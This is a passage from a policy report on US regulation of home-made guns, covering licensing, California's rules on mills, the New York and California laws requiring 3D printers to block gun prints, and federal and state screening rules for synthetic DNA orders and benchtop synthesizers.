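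Four days later, a federal appeals court threw out a lawsuit over the same rule by California and the gun-control group Giffords, who are on the opposite side of the debate (Stempel (2026), *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords 'ghost guns' challenge*). ATF may still change the rule, which it said in May 2026 it was still reviewing (*New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*). Crump reports on a gun-rights site, citing unnamed ATF sources, that a draft would allow some metal kits again but keep strict controls on polymer frames.

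The licensing requirement also faces a challenge. In *United States of America v. Jeremiah Micah Deare* (2026), a man sentenced for offenses that included conspiring to deal in guns without a license argued that the requirement is unconstitutional. On November 19, the Fifth Circuit held that the Second Amendment covers gun sales and sent the case back to the trial court. It did not strike down the requirement, and the government can still defend it by showing that it fits the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation, an argument the trial court had already accepted once. But the disputed section of the Gun Control Act also requires manufacturers to have licenses, so a final ruling against it could affect them.

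### California's rule on gun-making machines

California regulates some of the machines. Under *California Penal Code section 29185*, only a state-licensed gun manufacturer may buy or possess a computer-controlled mill or a 3D printer that has "the sole or primary function of manufacturing firearms". Selling one to anybody else in the state is also a crime, with an exception for businesses that supply licensed manufacturers. People who already owned such machines had 90 days to sell them to a permitted buyer, take them out of the state, give them to the police or dispose of them in another lawful way.

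A general-purpose mill falls outside this ban because its primary function is cutting metal into whatever its owner needs. But the same section forbids anyone without a state license from using any computer-controlled mill or 3D printer to make a gun. An unlicensed owner can therefore keep an ordinary mill but can't legally use it to make a receiver.

| Activity | Federal law | California law |
|---|---|---|
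| Making guns as a business | License and serial numbers | State license as well |
| Making one gun at home with hand tools | Generally no license or serial number | Serial number from the state |
| Making one gun at home with a computer-controlled mill or 3D printer | Generally no license or serial number | Crime without a state license |
| Owning a general-purpose mill | No license | No license |
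| Owning a mill whose primary function is making guns | No license | Only licensed manufacturers |

A purpose test like this depends heavily on how the seller describes the machine. Suppose a company sells a small mill with a fixture for holding AR-15 receivers and advertises it to gun owners. If the company stopped mentioning guns, called the mill a hobby machine and sold the fixture separately, the mill would cut the same parts, but a prosecutor would find it harder to prove that its primary function is making guns.

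California has tried to prevent this with civil liability. The California Department of Justice's *California Ghost Gun Laws Reference Guide* (2025) explains that a court will presume a violation if a seller promotes a mill's or printer's usefulness for making guns without verifying that buyers in California are licensed manufacturers. The presumption applies even if the seller says the machine has other capabilities, although the seller can rebut it. Victims and public lawyers, such as city attorneys, can sue. The law makes it risky to advertise a machine for making guns, but it doesn't affect a manufacturer that has never mentioned guns, even if its customers make them.

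Other California laws apply to making a gun. Someone who makes a gun at home must apply for a serial number and put it on the gun within 10 days of finishing it. An unlicensed person may make no more than three guns in a calendar year. Since January 2026, it has been a crime to knowingly help someone else make guns unlawfully. The police have to discover home manufacture before they can enforce these laws, and someone planning a crime is unlikely to apply for a serial number.

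### Laws on design files and the free-speech cases

Several state laws restrict the files that 3D printers need to make gun parts. A New Jersey law of November 2018 makes it a crime to distribute files for printing guns or gun components to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a manufacturer. It also bans unlicensed people from printing the guns. California relies on civil suits, in which anyone who knowingly distributes such files to a person without a federal manufacturer's license may have to compensate people injured with the resulting gun.

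The New Jersey law was a response to Defense Distributed, which publishes files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, and for AR-15 receivers. In July 2018 the state's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files for New Jersey residents. The company took them off its website and for several months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. It resumed publishing online in 2020 but now screens visitors and refuses people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms license. The company can control who downloads files from its site, but it cannot control copies that customers pass on.

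The company and the Second Amendment Foundation sued, arguing that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in February 2026. Krause (2026) wrote for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Code is expressive if its author uses it to communicate with people, and functional if it only tells a machine what to do.

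The court did not decide which kind of code the gun files are. The company's collection included design files, files ready to load into a printer, and plain text about assembly methods and federal gun laws, but its complaint did not explain what was expressive about each. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add this information, so the court upheld the dismissal of the case. The trial court had rejected the plaintiffs' Second Amendment claim because they hadn't alleged that anyone had tried to print a gun and been unable to.

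The company's lawyers object that this amounts to a "file-by-file" test. *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time to File a Petition* (Flores, 2026) argues that the ruling conflicts with other appeals courts' decisions about code. The company asked the Supreme Court to review the case in August 2026. The objection has some force, since a publisher with thousands of files would have to explain every one before a court would consider whether a law censors them. But a file that a printer can turn directly into a pistol has a physical effect that an essay about pistols does not. People who publish AI model weights can make similar arguments about speech.

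### Counts of recovered guns

In *VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court cited law enforcement reports that ghost guns used in crime rose from 1,600 in 2017 to more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF counted nearly 27,500 for 2023, about 17 times the 2017 figure.

These are counts of guns that police found and reported, and nobody knows how many ghost guns people have made. Some of the increase probably came from police learning to recognize and report them, since an officer in 2017 might have recorded one as an ordinary pistol with a missing serial number. But better reporting alone is unlikely to explain a seventeenfold rise.

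We also can't judge from these figures whether the 2022 rule worked. It took effect in August of that year, and many guns recovered in 2023 may have come from kits bought earlier. A fair test would need each kit's date of sale, which is not recorded for these guns. The totals also don't separate guns finished with a hand drill from printed ones. The California Department of Justice believes that most ghost guns began as unfinished frames or receivers, but that people are increasingly making them with printers and computer-controlled mills.

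The same department credits California's laws with contributing to significant reductions in gun violence and in recoveries of guns used in crime. This is plausible, because the state banned the sale of unserialized blanks as well as restricting machines, but the claim comes from an agency that enforces those laws. The effect of the rule on mills would be hard to isolate, because the state adopted many measures within a few years while federal rules were also changing.

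### When it is enough to license the maker

Licensing the maker works best when the dangerous product comes mainly from businesses that the government can find. A factory has premises, employees, customers and profits to lose, so it has good reasons to get a license and mark its guns, but a person with a 3D printer at home may have none of these things to lose. Federal law's exemption for home makers mattered little when few people had the skill to make a gun, but better tools and nearly finished parts have made it much more important.

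The regulated product also needs to be easy to identify. A gun has one part, the receiver, that the law can treat as the gun and that is large enough to carry a serial number. Even so, ATF and the courts have argued for years about how many holes can be left undrilled before the part no longer counts as a receiver. A product with no central component, or one that becomes dangerous only when combined with other things, would be even harder to define.

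When a business lets customers use its tools, Ruling 2015-1 can make the business responsible for what those customers make. This is reasonable for a machine shop, where the owner can see that a customer is making a receiver and stop the job. It would be less reasonable for a business that cannot recognize what its customers are making, or that handles thousands of jobs an hour. Laws in New York and California would instead require 3D printers to detect gun parts and block them from being printed.

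## Requiring 3D printers to refuse to print guns

In May 2026, New York became the first state to require gun-blocking software in 3D printers, and California followed in September. Both laws would make new printers check every design before printing it and refuse to print guns. Neither requirement has taken effect, and neither will unless experts first conclude that the software can work.

A 3D printer builds an object from thin layers of material, usually plastic. The same machine can make a toy, a replacement knob or a pistol frame. *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026) reports an industry estimate of more than 3 million printers worldwide, some of which cost only a few hundred dollars.

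### New York's law

New York's governor signed the requirement on May 27 as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) will forbid anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines this as technology that blocks every print job until an algorithm has determined from the file that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers, other major components, and devices that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun.

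The law's definition of a 3D printer also includes machines that cut material away by following a digital design, so it covers the five-axis mill. Only buyers who hold both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license are exempt, and the attorney general must approve each purchase in writing. A gunsmith could therefore buy an unrestricted mill, but a factory making aircraft parts could not.

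Before any of this applies, state agencies must convene a working group of experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence, firearms regulation and other fields. They have 90 days from the law's effective date to do so. The group then has a year to recommend performance standards, the state has nine months to turn them into rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If everyone uses all the time available, the ban will start around the middle of 2029. But if the group reports that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group finds that it is.

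The attorney general will be able to ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A $5,000 penalty for each machine applies only to a "gun industry member", a term from the state's law on gun businesses that may not cover an ordinary printer company.

### California's law

California's version is Assembly Bill 2047 (AB 2047), which the governor signed on September 26, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). Its first step depends on ASTM International, a private organization that publishes technical standards, publishing one for blocking technology in 3D printers. The final text requires the state's Department of Justice to check every quarter, starting no later than July 1, 2027, whether ASTM has done so, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026).

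If ASTM has done so, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish minimum performance requirements. A year after that, selling a printer that doesn't meet them becomes illegal. If the department found a suitable standard in July 2027 and used all 24 months, the ban would begin in July 2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban will probably never take effect.

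The law exempts printers "used exclusively" for making props in the entertainment industry, and the department may add other exceptions. But a shop can't know whether a film studio will also use its printer for other work. The law restricts only sales and other paid transfers, so people can keep the printers they already own. The final text has no exemption for second-hand sales, however, so once the ban starts, a hobbyist could break the law by selling an old printer. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) reports that existing machines are exempt, but this is only true if their owners don't sell them.

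Legislators weakened the bill considerably before passing it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June version, which would have started the ban in December 2029 whether or not ASTM had acted. The state would have published a list of compliant printers, and public lawyers could have sought $25,000 for each violation. The final law bans noncompliant sales but has no penalty of its own and gives nobody a specific right to sue. Public lawyers may still be able to enforce the ban through California's general law against unfair business practices.

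The June version also made it a misdemeanor to disable the software with the intent to make guns, or to sell a modified printer to help someone else make them illegally. That offense was still in the bill when a California Senate committee considered the bill on June 30, but the summaries of later versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) omit it, and it isn't in the law. Using a 3D printer to make a gun without a state license remains a crime in California, whatever software the printer runs. New York's sections on blocking technology don't make it a crime to disable the technology either, though the working group must recommend safeguards against disabling it.

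### From design file to refusal

Suppose someone wants to print a drawer handle. They start with a design file that describes the handle's shape. A program called a slicer divides the shape into horizontal layers and writes instructions for the movements that will produce each one. The printer's firmware, the built-in software that runs its motors, then carries out those instructions. As EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) explains, nothing in this last step requires the printer to represent the object as a whole. (EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes both laws.)

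A manufacturer could put the check in the slicer or the firmware. A slicer can examine the complete shape, but the printer would have to accept jobs only from slicers that perform the check. Firmware handles every job that reaches the printer, but the algorithm would have to work out the shape from a long list of movements. The June version of California's bill described both designs, and the final law doesn't specify which to use.

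Wherever the check takes place, the software compares the design with a library of known gun parts. New York may build such a library from design files and scans of seized guns, and share it with printer makers and software developers under security rules. The software can recognize modified versions of a known part by measuring dimensions and other features of the design's shape and calculating how closely they match those of the known part. If the match is close enough, the printer refuses the job. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor quoted by Lieb, compares the process to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph.

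Both statutes require slightly more than this. Printing can begin only after the algorithm has determined that the file would not produce a gun. Read literally, this means the printer must also refuse an unusual object that the software can't classify.

An object's shape doesn't always show what it is for. A harmless pipe can look like a gun part, and Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hook might resemble an auto sear, a small part that makes a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a model of a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a pistol. Even perfect recognition of gun parts wouldn't always settle whether a print job is legal, because printing a pistol frame from the same file can be lawful for a licensed manufacturer and a crime for someone else.

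### False alarms

Gun parts are probably a very small share of what people print, so even fairly accurate software could refuse far more harmless objects than gun parts. Suppose 100 of every million print jobs are gun parts, and the software detects 95 percent of them but wrongly refuses 1 percent of everything else. It would refuse 95 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects.

| | Refused | Printed | Total |
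|---|---|---|---|
| Gun parts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All jobs | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one refusal in a hundred is correct:

95 ÷ 10,094 ≈ 0.9 percent

Catching all 100 guns would barely change this, since it would add only five correct refusals. Reducing wrong refusals would help much more. If the software wrongly refused one harmless object in 10,000 instead of one in 100, there would be about 100 wrong refusals, and nearly half of all refusals would be correct. The simplest way to reduce wrong refusals is to require a closer match before refusing a job, but the software would then probably miss more gun parts.

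These rates are invented, and the real ones will depend on the software and on what people print. The June version of California's bill would have required the state to set acceptable rates for both kinds of error. The final law doesn't mention error rates, although the department could still include them in its requirements.

Some users would also get more wrong refusals than others. Someone who prints pipe fittings might get one every week, while someone who prints drawer handles might never get one. The harm depends on how quickly a mistake is corrected. A user who can get it fixed in a minute loses little, but a small business that has to wait two days for the manufacturer to review a file may miss an order. Neither law requires an appeal process, or requires printers to report refused jobs to the police. The laws are better without a reporting requirement, because investigators would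 have to sort through more than 10,000 reports to find 95 gun parts.

### Why banknotes are easier to recognize

Copiers and image-editing programs have blocked attempts to reproduce banknotes for many years. Many color copiers check for a pattern of small rings printed on euro notes and several other currencies. Adobe Photoshop and some other programs use a separate system, which detects a protected note and stops the user from editing or printing it. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, an association of central banks, developed that system and supplies it to hardware and software companies, which adopt it voluntarily. The group keeps the technical details secret.

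Unlike gun regulators, a central bank designs the object that the software has to find. It can print marks on its notes for machines to detect, and it can have the software updated before it issues a new series. Each currency has only a few denominations, each with a fixed size and appearance. A counterfeit also has to look like the original, which limits how much a counterfeiter can change the design.

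EFF argues that firearms "aren't a highly specific design like paper currency", since many different shapes can perform the same few mechanical functions. False alarms are also more of a burden when screening for gun parts than for banknotes, because plenty of people need tubes, hooks and brackets, while hardly anyone has a lawful need for an accurate full-size copy of a banknote.

The comparison is closer for gun files already widely shared online, because those designs are known and a library can contain them. California's June version would have required software to detect at least these files and modified versions of them, which seems more achievable than recognizing every possible gun.

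### The case for blocking and the doubts about feasibility

The main argument for these laws is that they could stop a gun from being made. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's bill, said after the signing that it "stops these weapons at the source", according to *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026). Licensing gun makers and requiring serial numbers do little to stop someone from secretly printing a gun at home. Everytown for Gun Safety's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) describes an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns.

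Bauer-Kahan also cited an Everytown report that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024. An increase that large can start from a very small base, and federal counts of ghost guns don't list printed ones separately. EFF replies that people who commit gun violence nearly always use commercially made guns. Both claims can be true. A legislature may reasonably want to act before printed guns become common, but their rarity in shootings today limits how many the software could prevent in the next few years.

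Everytown told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the necessary technology already exists. An employee of Physna, which develops software for searching 3D shapes and presumably wants to sell it for this purpose, told Lieb that the method is mature and ready to use. All3DP's *Lawmakers vs Logic* looked into another product that legislators had cited, from a small Spanish company, and found only a 2024 press release.

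Many people who know the machines are skeptical. Weinberg (2026), who oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, accepts gun control as a legitimate aim but argues that technical problems keep this kind of screening from working. Some in the industry still support such laws. ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) reports that printer manufacturers helped write New York's law. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, supports the legislation in both states, though he told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it more of a political statement.

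Supporters can answer that the software doesn't have to stop everyone. The June version of California's bill expressly barred the standards from requiring a perfect success rate. A teenager who downloads a popular gun file on impulse may well give up when the printer refuses to print it, while someone who makes guns for sale has more reason to persist. The value of an imperfect check therefore depends on how many printed guns each kind of maker produces, which the recovery figures don't show.

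Both legislatures left others to decide whether the software is feasible, so it matters who decides. Stevenson predicts that ASTM will never publish a standard because reliable detection is impossible, which would leave California's ban permanently on hold. EFF worries that New York's working group could include companies that hope to sell the software and so have an interest in finding it feasible. The law doesn't require the group to work in public.

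### Privacy and open-source firmware

Because the software has to check every job, it examines far more lawful designs than unlawful ones. EFF's main privacy concern is that manufacturers will run these checks on remote servers, so users would have to upload unreleased products, artwork and customers' designs. EFF's *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) describes this as corporate surveillance.

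Neither law requires users' files to be sent to a remote server. A manufacturer could run the check on the printer or the user's computer, which would download updates to the library without uploading anything. This would solve most of the privacy problem, but a cheap printer may not have enough computing power to compare complicated shapes, and remote servers would be easier for the manufacturer to maintain. A standard requiring local checks would be more convincing than a promise from each company to run them locally.

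Open-source firmware raises a different difficulty because anyone can inspect and change its code. Hobbyists use it to repair old printers, add features or improve print quality. A manufacturer that must ensure every job passes a check has a reason to lock its printers to its own software. EFF fears this would tie customers to one company, exclude smaller competitors and burden volunteer developers with standards they can't realistically meet.

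The June version of California's bill required the state to consider designs compatible with open-source software if they worked at least as well as the others. The final law doesn't require this, although the department could still allow such designs. The final law also drops the crime of disabling the software. This removes one of EFF's objections, since individual users no longer face prosecution under the law, but manufacturers still have an incentive to lock their machines.

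These effects could spread beyond the two states. Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts that manufacturers will face enough pressure to change their printers for every market. A buyer in Ohio or Germany might then get software that no local law requires. It is also unsettled whether such requirements are constitutional. The California committee acknowledged that making companies install particular software might count as compelled speech, and it called it a new step to put a limiting device on machines that can make more than guns.

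### What built-in refusal depends on

Blocking technology works best when the job alone shows that it is prohibited, regardless of who submits it or why. A 3D printer has to infer a part's purpose from its shape, which is much harder than sensing that a machine has been moved, as the relocation detector in a milling machine does. Regulators can make the printer's task easier by limiting the ban to distinctive parts or known files, but with each limit the ban covers fewer guns.

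The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on how rare prohibited jobs are. A 1 percent rate would be tolerable if half of all jobs were gun parts, but if only one in 10,000 were, most refusals would be mistakes. A higher rate would be acceptable if mistakes could be corrected quickly and privately, though someone would have to pay for the reviewers.

Someone must also keep the software current after the sale. People publish new gun designs, so a library that is complete when a printer leaves the factory will be out of date within a few years. A manufacturer can send updates only while it is in business and the printer is online, whereas a company that hosts an AI model can change what the model refuses for all users at once.

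Finally, the rule has to cover most of the machines in use. Both laws apply to future sales, so the millions of printers already in homes and workshops will keep working without the software. If a typical printer lasts five years, a ban that starts in 2030 would cover only some of the printers in use in 2033.

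## Screening DNA orders and the buyers of synthesizers

Many companies that make DNA to order check both the design and the customer, whereas a printer with blocking software would check only the design. A researcher sends in a sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's chemical units (its bases), and the company builds the strand and ships it. Laboratories use these strands to develop vaccines, medical tests and crops, but someone could also order part of a virus the same way.

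The Federal Select Agent Program restricts who in the United States may possess certain dangerous organisms and toxins. DNA synthesis weakens that control because a person may no longer need a sample of an organism to get its genes. Apart from that program, no single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Screening of DNA orders has therefore depended mostly on government guidance and a common protocol written by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group.

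### Comparing the sequence

*Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), from the health department's emergency-preparedness office, ASPR, describes both checks. Under it, a provider's software examines an order in short stretches, called windows, and finds the known sequence closest to each one. A window counts as a sequence of concern if its closest match comes from a regulated organism or toxin, unless the same sequence also occurs in an unregulated one. Dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so without this exception providers would have to investigate many orders that pose no danger.

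The guidance set the window at 200 bases and recommended reducing it to 50 within three years. It gives the same windows in amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as 66 and 16. Cells read genes three bases at a time, and each group of three stands for one amino acid:

200 ÷ 3 ≈ 66.7

50 ÷ 3 ≈ 16.7

The software compares proteins as well as DNA because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. A cell could read the DNA in either direction and from any of three starting points, so the software checks all six possible translations. Comparing shorter stretches lets it detect smaller pieces of a dangerous gene, but can also produce more false alarms because short sequences are more likely to resemble something by coincidence.

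The provider also needs a list of sequences to look for. It can start with those of the regulated organisms and toxins, and ASPR wants providers to add any other sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Publishing such a list would be dangerous, because a malicious reader could learn from it which genes do harm. DNA providers can use a list that their customers never see, whereas drug regulators publish their list of precursors, even though traffickers read it, because companies need it to comply.

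### One flagged order

Suppose a two-person company that says it develops medical tests orders a gene 900 bases long. The provider confirms the company's identity, as it should for every order, and does not find its name on a government list of people and organizations under trade restrictions. The provider's screening software then reports that part of the gene most closely matches a regulated toxin.

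At this point, New York's law would require a printer to refuse a comparable job, but a DNA provider tells the customer that the order contains a sequence of concern and asks what it is for. A company developing a test for a toxin, for example, may well need part of the toxin's gene. The provider can ask for a business license, a research plan, a grant number, earlier publications, or the name of the institution's biosafety officer, who oversees the safe handling of biological material. A university laboratory could provide most of this information in one email, and can avoid the delay by sending it with the order.

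This customer promises a research plan but never sends one. Nobody at the company can say who approved the work, and the delivery address is a rented mailbox. A disorganized start-up might look much the same, but the provider doesn't have to prove bad intent. If its questions don't resolve the concern, ASPR advises it to refuse the order and contact the FBI's local weapons of mass destruction coordinator. The provider then files the order, the match, its questions and its reasons for refusing, and keeps them for at least three years, or eight if that is not too burdensome.

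The ordered sequence is itself what export control calls a red flag, so the customer has to supply evidence of a legitimate use. This evidence usually exists already, because scientists have employers, grants and publications.

As with precursors, a customer refused by one supplier can still try another. The guidance encourages companies to develop secure ways to detect when a customer has split an order among several of them. A federal policy issued in November 2026 has screening services report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, who could then notice the second attempt.

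### When the customer owns the machine

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organization, found that machines then on the market could make only short strands and were not yet a practical alternative to ordering a gene from a company. Professional forecasters consulted by the institute expected a machine able to make 5,000 bases around September 2028, with the middle half of their estimates running from August 2027 to May 2030. They also expected few sales, with a median forecast of 54 such machines worldwide.

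*Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, Carter's study based on more than 30 interviews, warns that these machines could move DNA production away from the companies that now screen orders. A company that fills an ordinary order sees both the customer and the sequence. The maker of a synthesizer sees the customer only at the sale, and may never learn what the machine produces. Carter recommends that makers vet both buyers and users, and that the machine screen every fragment before making it.

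The screening software can run on the machine itself or on a remote server. Supporters of screening on the machine point out that hackers could steal unreleased designs from a connected device, and that some laboratories forbid internet connections. IFP prefers remote screening. A disconnected machine can refuse a job, but nobody finds out if the same user keeps trying, and the machine can't compare its jobs with those on other machines. It would also be hard to keep its list of sequences up to date.

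IFP describes a way to screen remotely without connecting the machine. The user sends the sequence from another computer to a screening server. If the server approves the sequence, it issues a digital certificate for it, tied to a small hardware token. The user carries the token into the laboratory, and the machine makes only the sequence the certificate covers. IFP says the screening organization SecureDNA has already implemented this on benchtop machines. ASPR also suggests cryptographic methods that let a server check an order without revealing its contents, which would answer much of the privacy objection raised against print-blocking software.

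A laboratory that closes may sell its synthesizer to someone the maker has never vetted, a problem that ordinary DNA providers don't have. ASPR suggests that makers ask owners to report transfers, or require every new user to open an account that the maker verifies. Requiring an account works better, because a new owner can't use the machine without contacting the maker. Many people in an institution may share one machine, so the 2024 federal framework expected makers to check that a buyer's institution would help limit access to legitimate users, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

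The maker may also have some control through reagents, the chemicals that the machine uses up. If the machine accepts only the maker's own reagents, its owner has to keep buying them from the maker, as a drug laboratory has to keep buying precursors. The maker can vet the owner at each purchase, even if it sold the machine before any screening rules existed. However, proprietary reagents also tie honest customers to one supplier, which can charge them more.

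ASPR encourages synthesizer makers to have each machine record what it has made, and wants prohibited requests and attempts to tamper with the screening to trigger a report in real time. An investigator who found a dangerous strand could compare it with these records. A milling machine or a pill press usually leaves no comparable history.

### Federal rules from 2010 to 2026

The US government first issued voluntary guidance for DNA providers in 2010, and the industry turned it into its own standards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The 2010 guidance covered double-stranded DNA. ASPR's 2023 guidance covered all DNA and RNA and added recommendations for benchtop synthesizers, but it was still voluntary.

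In April 2024 the White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, under which federal agencies were to require research grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that followed the framework. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Nucleic Acid Synthesis Policies* explains that providers and synthesizer makers certified their own compliance, either on a public website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency. Makers had to vet buyers of synthesizers from the start. The duty to screen the sequences made on those machines was due to begin in October 2026, when the minimum length for screening was also due to fall from 200 bases to 50.

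President Trump's May 2025 executive order on biological research interrupted this schedule by requiring agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement was released on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats and supports mandatory screening.

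The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must put every order of 50 bases or more through a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both suppliers and screening services, so a company's own statement that it complies will no longer be enough.

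A certified synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, though limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has checked. This resembles the blocking requirement for 3D printers, except that the government will test the screening service and the buyer has already been checked separately.

Grant recipients who violate the policy can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. False statements about compliance could also bring liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to monitor their laboratories' purchases. The policy doesn't apply to hobbyists or privately funded start-ups, because they have no federal grants.

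### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's AB 1864, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, regulates DNA companies regardless of who their customers are. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), requires any company that makes synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in California, or sells them to a customer there, to follow the 2024 federal framework and say so on a public website. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $5,000 per day of violation.

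The framework was written as advice, but the law requires providers and makers to take the steps the framework says they "should" take. Steps that are only "encouraged" remain optional. Steps due to begin in October 2026 or later, including the 50-base threshold and the screening of jobs on benchtop machines, have no effect in California before October 13, 2027.

The California law adopts the federal framework as revised in September 2024 and expressly excludes later federal versions. The White House replaced that framework five weeks after the law was signed. Until the legislature amends the law, a company that supplies both private and federally funded laboratories in California will have to follow two sets of rules. The rules overlap a good deal, but the state accepts a company's own statement of compliance, while the federal government will test compliance.

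Congress has not passed a national screening mandate. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every provider selling to American customers to screen DNA orders. Providers would also face audits and tests in which people try to get prohibited orders through. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the bill as one of several bipartisan proposals. A House bill, introduced on August 31, 2026, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)).

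In mid-November, NTI urged the sponsors to combine the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the combined bill. NTI wants it to cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as DNA providers.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds | Makers of synthesizers |
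|---|---|---|---|
| ASPR guidance, 2023 | Voluntary | Nobody | Should vet buyers and build in screening |
| White House framework, 2024 | Replaced, but California law still uses it | Recipients of federal life-science research money | Had to vet buyers to supply grantees; job checks due October 2026 |
| National policy, November 2026 | In force by stages until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science money | Need certification to supply grantees; machines must refuse unauthorized jobs |
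| AB 1864 | Signed | Companies that make or sell in California | Same duties as the framework; job checks from October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Bill | Providers selling to US customers | NTI wants the final law to cover them |

### The case for a mandate

In June 2026, scientists, security experts and executives asked Congress in a letter to make screening compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped organize the letter. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies also signed.

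The letter, published as GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, argues for keeping records of orders as well as screening them. Some sequences raise no concern on their own, so even a careful provider may become suspicious only after comparing orders. Records also help investigators trace a strand to its buyer, which may deter people from trying to misuse synthetic DNA. The signatories wanted one national standard instead of conflicting state laws, and California passed its own law less than four months later.

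AI executives have a stake in this proposal. Many biosecurity experts worry that AI models will help people design or make dangerous organisms, and mandatory DNA screening would add a barrier at a later step, at another industry's expense. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy puts the duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. The executives may still be right, because a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes the DNA, and a check at that point applies whether the design came from an AI model, a textbook or the customer's own work.

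Competition is another reason to mandate screening. IFP reports that DNA companies sell close to cost, and in some cases below it, so a company that pays for software and reviewers can lose business to one that doesn't. Because voluntary screening is uneven, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of getting more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. A funding condition helps because suppliers want to sell to universities, but those that serve only private customers still save money by not screening.

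### Objections about cost, competition and foreign suppliers

Screening costs money even for a company that wants to do it. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists among the main barriers the cost of developing screening tools and the difficulty of fitting them into existing business practices. Its remedy is shared software called the Common Mechanism. Shared software lowers the cost of checking sequences more than the cost of checking customers, because someone still has to read each customer's answers and decide whether to believe them.

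Large companies that already screen can comply with a screening mandate more easily than a new competitor can. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules meant to control it. Support for a rule from large DNA companies is therefore better evidence that they can accept it than that it is well designed. Hopkins recommends expanding the American industry that screens orders for other companies, which would spare small providers from building their own systems.

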